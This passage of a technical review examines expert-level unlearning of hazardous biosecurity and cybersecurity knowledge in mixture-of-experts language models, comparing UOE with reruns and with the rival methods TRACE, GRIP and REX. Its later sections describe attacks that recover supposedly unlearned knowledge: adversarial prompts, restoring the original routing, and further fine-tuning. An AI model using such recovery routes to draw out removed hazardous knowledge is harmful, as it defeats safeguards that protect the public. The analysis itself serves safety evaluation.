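| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WMDP | 0.380 | 0.286 | 0.272 | 0.542 | 0.518 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, RWKU | 0.424 | 0.072 | 0.211 | 0.598 | 0.592 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, RWKU | 0.538 | 0.013 | 0.118 | 0.539 | 0.518 |

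Using the target expert causes more forgetting than using a random one in three of the four cases. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite on WMDP, the random expert causes slightly more, which Zhuang and colleagues do not discuss. The size of the random expert's effect is as much of a problem for them. On RWKU, it cut Qwen1.5-MoE's score by half and DeepSeek-V2-Lite's by over three quarters.

An expert picked at random from over a thousand is unlikely to hold half of a model's knowledge about 100 celebrities. The anchor loss may explain the result, if the random runs used it. It would pull the router towards the selected expert, sending tokens through an expert that previously received few of them. Unlearning could then make that expert disruptive, while the facts themselves might remain in other experts.

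A test of affinity ranks raises a similar doubt. Zhuang and colleagues took the top expert from each layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, ranked these experts by affinity score, and unlearned RWKU through one at a time.

| Rank of the layer's top expert | Affinity score | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.211 | 0.549 |
| 2 | 0.196 | 0.548 |
| 3 | 0.170 | 0.545 |
| 13 | 0.112 | 0.545 |
| 20 | 0.094 | 0.544 |
| 23 | 0.084 | 0.426 |
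| 26 | 0.062 | 0.236 |

The 2024 preprint presents these figures as evidence that UOE is robust to the choice of layer, while the ACL version presents them as evidence that high affinity matters. Both readings have some support, since the first 20 ranks hardly differ and utility falls steeply after that. But affinity differs only slightly between ranks 20 and 23 (0.094 against 0.084), so something else about those layers, such as their position in the model, may be responsible for the sharp drop in utility between them.

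The part of the table where results are similar across layers matters more for the theory. If editing an expert works equally well in many different layers, success with one expert cannot show that the knowledge was stored there. Each edit might instead break a chain of processing that runs through all the layers.

The anchor loss made very little difference in the only experiment that varied its strength, which used GA on DeepSeek-V2-Lite with RWKU. Utility was 0.5435 without it, 0.5485 with α = 1, and about 0.547 with α = 100 or 1,000. The forget score was zero throughout. Standard GA has a utility of 0.5195 here, so restricting the update to one expert and its router accounts for over 80% of UOE's advantage in utility. However, standard GA did little harm in this setting, so the anchor had little to prevent. A test on WMDP, where GA cut the same model's utility to 0.315, would have been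 more informative.

### How far the comparisons can be trusted

All of these results come from single runs, which matters little for a difference as large as 0.34 against 0.50. The anchor's half-point difference, the tie with ESFT and the random expert's small lead on DeepSeek-V2-Lite are less certain.

Zhuang and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 4 for standard GA, GDIFF and NPO, but a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and a batch size of 16 for UOE. Some difference is reasonable, because a method that changes so few parameters may need larger steps. But larger batches also make updates less noisy, which could explain part of UOE's advantage. In the RMU comparison, the two versions differ in depth as well as in the number of experts, because standard RMU updates all experts in layers 5 to 7 while UOE works deeper in the model.

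The reported results also come from chosen checkpoints. Under GA, forgetting and damage both grow during training, so the stopping point largely determines the balance between them. Comparing the methods at equal forget accuracy would solve this, and the tests of expert number and rank are supposed to do so at a score of about 0.25. For RWKU, however, that score doesn't match the main results. The rank test is labeled RMU and reports a utility of 0.5485 for the top-ranked expert, but the main results list the same utility under GA, with a forget score of zero. The Qwen1.5-MoE test of spreading experts over layers has the same problem, with a stated score of about 0.25 but a score of 0.006 in the main results.

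The evidence also comes from only two benchmarks, RWKU and the cybersecurity part of WMDP.

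## Reruns by other groups and tests of what remains

### Does the result replicate?

Two other groups have rerun UOE, and both found that it keeps far more utility than standard unlearning on WMDP. Zhu and colleagues repeated the RMU experiment on Qwen1.5-MoE and got a forget accuracy of 0.25 and a utility of 0.53, against 0.254 and 0.535 in the original. Plain RMU gave a utility of 0.38. They also ran UOE on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Zhuang and colleagues never tried, and it raised utility on WMDP by 5 to 23 points under all four base methods.

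The close match on Qwen1.5-MoE may be partly luck. Zhu and colleagues report a utility of up to 0.63 for this model after unlearning with their own method, but Zhuang's group measured only 0.598 before any unlearning. Unlearning is unlikely to improve general knowledge, so Zhu and colleagues probably put worked examples in the prompt, as they did in their main experiments, which would raise all their scores. If so, UOE reduced the model's utility somewhat more in the rerun than in the original.

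Xie and colleagues ran UOE on WMDP with both of the original models. They report one utility score per method, so they apparently made each model unlearn cybersecurity and biosecurity together.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE: cyber | Qwen1.5-MoE: bio | Qwen1.5-MoE: utility | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: cyber | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: bio | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.424 | 0.654 | 0.595 | 0.395 | 0.586 | 0.567 |
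| GA | 0.296 | 0.265 | 0.322 | 0.293 | 0.270 | 0.331 |
| GDIFF | 0.266 | 0.247 | 0.230 | 0.299 | 0.327 | 0.372 |
| NPO | 0.269 | 0.247 | 0.248 | 0.225 | 0.253 | 0.247 |
| UOE | 0.255 | 0.267 | 0.492 | 0.305 | 0.260 | 0.455 |
| ESFT | 0.300 | 0.266 | 0.532 | 0.259 | 0.240 | 0.510 |

UOE easily beats the three standard methods but loses to ESFT, which trains selected experts in every layer and freezes the routers. On Qwen1.5-MoE, this reverses the original ranking, in which UOE led 0.501 to 0.451. ESFT left more cybersecurity knowledge in that model, which may explain part of its lead. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, ESFT did better than UOE on all three scores.

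UOE's utility is also lower than in the original experiments. The size of the drop is hard to tell because Xie and colleagues don't state which base method they combined with UOE, most likely GA or GDIFF. Compared with the original results for those two, utility in the rerun is 1 to 4 points lower on Qwen1.5-MoE and 3 to 5 points lower on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Forgetting two subjects with one expert could explain the drop, and so could the learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Xie and colleagues describe that rate as UOE's original setting, but the ACL paper gives 10⁻⁴. Zhu and colleagues list a lower rate, 3 × 10⁻⁵, for every method.

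Both groups propose rival methods, so they had more reason to tune their own method than UOE. That weakens their evidence that UOE is worse than their methods, but it makes their agreement that UOE beats standard unlearning more convincing, since they had nothing to gain from that result.

The forgetting replicated too. On Qwen1.5-MoE, editing one expert and its router took the biosecurity score from 0.654 almost to chance, a much larger drop than is possible on the cybersecurity score. Xie and colleagues also ran UOE on the Harry Potter version of MUSE with Qwen3-30B-A3B. Changing one of the model's 6,144 experts cut the score on questions about the books from 45.8 to 11.4, close to the 10.7 reached by their own method. These forget scores don't support their argument that a single expert provides too little capacity for unlearning. UOE's weakness is its side effects, as the score for knowledge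 the model should have kept fell from 62.5 to 55.5.

The low score could still reflect broken output rather than lost knowledge. On the word-for-word recall test, the original model scored 15.9, within the range MUSE reports for models that had never seen the text. The model had little memorised text to remove, yet UOE lowered the score to 0.3 and ESFT lowered it to 0, both far below that range.

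### Protecting the experts that unlearning hits hardest

Xie and colleagues attribute much of the damage to an imbalance between the forget and retain losses within individual experts. GDIFF averages each loss over all N tokens of its data, so an expert that processes only n of them receives their average gradient scaled by n/N. Write $p^f$ and $p^r$ for this share n/N on the forget and retain sets, and $\bar g^f$ and $\bar g^r$ for the average gradients. The total gradient for the expert is

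$$-\,p^f\,\bar g^f + \lambda\, p^r\,\bar g^r$$

Suppose an expert processes 40% of forget-set tokens but only 2% of retain-set tokens. With λ = 1 and average gradients of equal size, the forget term is 20 times as strong as the retain term for this expert. Raising λ to 20 would balance the two, but for an expert with the opposite shares, the retain term would then be 400 times as strong as the forget term, so no single λ suits both experts. This problem may affect UOE especially, since it picks an expert for its heavy use on the forget set.

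The average gradients change during training, so the formula doesn't show how serious the problem is. A model that already predicts ordinary text well starts with a small retain gradient. Once unlearning damages an expert, that gradient grows and opposes unlearning more strongly.

A test with different retain data gives the explanation some support. Xie and colleagues replaced WikiText with biology and cybersecurity texts, which the routers send to more of the same experts as the forget set. Ordinary GDIFF, with no selection of experts, then did about as well as their own method on both models. The greater overlap in routing may be the reason, but texts on neighbouring subjects would also protect related knowledge directly, even in a dense model. Either way, much of the utility loss that motivated UOE may come from using a generic retain set.

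Their method, TRACE, works with a generic retain set and has two parts. It first selects experts with an outlier rule. For every expert in the model, it computes the share of forget-set tokens that the expert processes, then finds the first and third quartiles of these shares, $Q_1$ and $Q_3$. It selects every expert whose share is at least

$$Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

If the quartiles are 3% and 9%, the threshold is 18%. The number of experts selected therefore depends on how the forget set spreads over the model. TRACE updates only these experts and does not change the routers.

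The other part gives extra weight to retain-set tokens that pass through the selected experts. If an expert processes 20% of forget-set tokens but only 5 of 100 retain-set tokens, giving those five a weight of 4 raises its weighted share to 20%. One token can pass through several selected experts, so TRACE finds weights $\alpha_i \ge 1$ that bring all the shares close to their targets together:

$$\min_{\alpha \ge 1}\ \left\| \frac{M^\top \alpha}{N_r} - p^f \right\|^2 + \gamma\,\| \alpha - 1 \|^2$$

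M records which selected experts each of the $N_r$ retain-set tokens uses, and γ sets how strongly the weights are kept near 1. This step lengthened training by about 5% on the Harry Potter task.

An ablation on WMDP separates the two parts. Forget accuracy here is the average over cybersecurity and biosecurity.

| Version | Qwen1.5-MoE: forget accuracy | Qwen1.5-MoE: utility | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: forget accuracy | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: utility |
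|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDIFF on the whole model | 0.256 | 0.230 | 0.313 | 0.372 |
| GDIFF on the selected experts | 0.266 | 0.573 | 0.249 | 0.534 |
| TRACE (selection and reweighting) | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.264 | 0.554 |

TRACE ends within 1.4 points of each original model's utility. Selection alone produces 98% of the gain on Qwen1.5-MoE and 89% on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Reweighting, the part the gradient argument motivates, adds only 1 or 2 points and slightly weakens forgetting. Reweighting has a larger effect on Harry Potter, where it raises the score for retained knowledge from 55.2 to 66.0. The original model scored only 62.5, so part of that gain must be new learning from the retain set, which comes from a Harry Potter fan wiki.

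The selection result is the better argument for updating several experts. Like the ESFT result, it conflicts with UOE's collapse when applied to three experts in different layers. The routers may again explain the difference, since UOE trains them and TRACE doesn't. The base method may also explain it, since the three-expert experiment used GA without a retain loss. TRACE's lead over UOE doesn't isolate the effect of updating more experts either, because TRACE ran for 300 steps to UOE's 100, at a quarter of UOE's learning rate.

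### Constraining the routers

Zhu and colleagues' method, GRIP, instead lets unlearning change all the experts but restricts how the routers can change. One version uses the post-training correction described earlier, and the other applies a constraint during training.

Let $\Delta_j$ be a proposed change to the router's row of weights for expert j. For every retain-set input x, GRIP requires

$$\Delta_j \cdot x = 0 \ \text{ if expert } j \text{ was chosen for } x, \qquad \Delta_j \cdot x \le \tau \ \text{ otherwise}$$

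where τ is the gap between expert j's score and the lowest score among the chosen experts. The chosen experts keep their scores and no other expert can overtake them, so the selection stays the same.

To meet the equality, GRIP removes the part of the update that points along x:

$$\Delta_j' = \Delta_j - \frac{\Delta_j \cdot x}{\|x\|^2}\,x$$

If x = (2, 0) and the proposed update is (0.3, 0.4), the corrected update is (0, 0.4), which changes the router without changing its score for this input. For several inputs, GRIP removes the part of the update that lies in the space they span. This leaves many directions available for updates, because router inputs in Qwen3-30B-A3B have 2,048 dimensions and the retain-set inputs that use a given expert typically span about 50. For the inequality, GRIP checks randomly drawn inputs and corrects the update where it exceeds the limit.

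The constraint covers only the current batch of retain-set text, so routing may still shift on other text. The constraint also makes training take 1.71 times as long. A stricter version, which fixed every expert's score on retain-set text, preserved utility well (0.68) but left forget accuracy at 0.38.

On Qwen1.5-MoE with RMU, utility was 0.61 with the training-time constraint, 0.63 with the post-training correction and 0.53 with UOE. The table shows WMDP results on Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose original utility is about 0.70, and its GRIP columns refer to the training-time constraint.

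| Base method | Utility, standard | Utility, UOE | Utility, GRIP | Forget accuracy, UOE | Forget accuracy, GRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDIFF | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| GA with a drift penalty (KL) | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| RMU | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

GRIP leads UOE by 7 to 9 points throughout. Their forget accuracies roughly match, except under NPO, where GRIP forgot more, so milder unlearning doesn't explain the lead.

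GRIP differs from UOE in both the router constraint and the number of experts it updates. An ablation with RMU on the same model varies these two factors separately. "Soft" means a penalty on the router, and "hard" means the projection. Recovery is how much forget accuracy rises in the residual-knowledge test described below.

| Router constraint | Experts updated | Forget accuracy | Utility | Routing stability | Recovery |
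|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | One (UOE) | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 8 points |
| Soft | All | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 7 points |
| Hard | One | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 7 points |
| Hard | All (GRIP) | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 3 points |

With a soft penalty, updating one expert beats updating all of them by 11 points, which agrees with the original finding that one is best. But with the hard constraint, updating all experts wins by 5 points. The advantage of updating a single expert may therefore result from poorly controlled routing rather than from the knowledge being stored in one place.

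The form of the soft penalty is somewhat uncertain. Zhu and colleagues describe UOE's penalty as an L2 norm on the router's weights, but Zhuang and colleagues apply the anchor loss to the router's outputs. A penalty on changes to the weights would hold the router near its original state, while the anchor loss pulls it towards the target expert. If the code matches the description, the rerun tested a variant of UOE. The difference may matter little when only one expert is changed, since removing the anchor loss lowered performance by only half a point in the one experiment that tested this. It could matter more when all experts and their routers change, so the figure of 0.47 is the least certain in the table.

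Routing drift also does not fully explain the difference in utility. Zhu and colleagues say that updating all experts under a soft penalty amplifies the drift, but routing stability is almost the same with one expert (0.89) as with all (0.88), while utility differs by 11 points.

It is unclear why the training-time constraint reaches a stability of 0.96. Freezing the routers satisfies the constraint perfectly, since an update of zero changes no scores, but it gave a stability of only 0.57 because the inputs to later routers drifted. The constraint doesn't correct that drift either. Perhaps the routers still absorb some of the unlearning on forget-set text, so the experts change less than they do with frozen routers.

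### Is the knowledge gone?

A model can score at chance and still contain the knowledge it was trained to forget. To test for this, Zhuang and colleagues unlearned the celebrity facts of RWKU from DeepSeek-V2-Lite with UOE and GA, then used an automated attack to find 400 prompts that might make the model answer. The forget score was 0.01 both before and after the attack, and the target expert still had the highest affinity score in its layer.

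This is weak evidence that the facts are gone. The attack aims to make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, but an unlearned model fails to answer for a different reason. A model that produces nonsense about the celebrities would also pass.

Zhu and colleagues ran two tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B after unlearning with RMU on WMDP. In the first, they made the unlearned model use the experts that the original model would have chosen. In the second, they changed only the prompts. The figures are forget accuracies, and those for the prompt test are averages over two kinds of prompt.

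| Method | Normal | Original experts restored | Changed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RMU | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.375 |
| UOE | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.335 |
| GRIP | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.285 |

They summarise the first test as recovering 11% of forgotten answers after standard unlearning, 8% after UOE and 3% after GRIP, but these figures are percentage-point increases in accuracy, not shares of the lost answers. Part of UOE's apparent forgetting therefore comes from altered routing, and ordinary changes to the prompt undo about as much of the forgetting as the first test did.

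The differences are less certain than the ranking suggests. Zhu and colleagues regard GRIP's 3 points as within the noise, and UOE's improvement over standard RMU is also 3 points. The expert test includes only questions whose routing had shifted, and these can differ between methods. It also appears to compare the result with normal accuracy on all questions. Still, GRIP also does best in the prompt test, which doesn't depend on routing shifts.

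In the ablation, neither the hard constraint nor the wider update reduced recovery much by itself, but the two together did. This fits Zhu and colleagues' claim that knowledge survives in experts that UOE never edits, although they didn't examine those experts directly.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence on where such knowledge sits. Its method, REX, adds eight new experts to every layer, trains the model to concentrate hazardous knowledge in them, and then deletes them. In the 40-layer model Intern-S2, deleting these 320 experts lowered biosecurity accuracy from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting 320 randomly chosen original experts barely changed it. The added experts held relevant knowledge, but the model kept over 70% of its margin above chance, even after training meant to concentrate that knowledge in them. Jin and colleagues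 then needed a light round of RMU to remove most of the rest. It therefore seems unlikely that a single expert in an ordinary model could hold nearly all of the model's knowledge of a subject.

None of the three studies that ran UOE tested whether further training restores the unlearned knowledge. Jin and colleagues tested this for REX and seven other unlearning methods by fine-tuning three MoE models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions with the life-science material removed. The figures below are biosecurity accuracies for the models treated with RMU.

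| Model | Original | After RMU | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.2% | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 37.4% | 82.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 78.9% | 29.2% | 60.8% |

In biosecurity, the models regained between 64% and 97% of the accuracy they had lost. The new text can hardly have taught them that much, and the same training raised the original models' scores by about 1 point at most, so most of the knowledge must have remained after unlearning. In cybersecurity, the models regained between 37% and 67% of the lost accuracy. REX held up better, with biosecurity accuracy on Qwen3.5 rising from 32.4% to 42.8%, though its developers chose the test and the baselines.

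Jin and colleagues expect UOE to share the weakness because it overwrites values in an expert that the model keeps. This is plausible but untested. UOE's success with randomly chosen experts suggests that it works mainly by disrupting how the model processes a subject. If so, further training would only have to repair the disruption.
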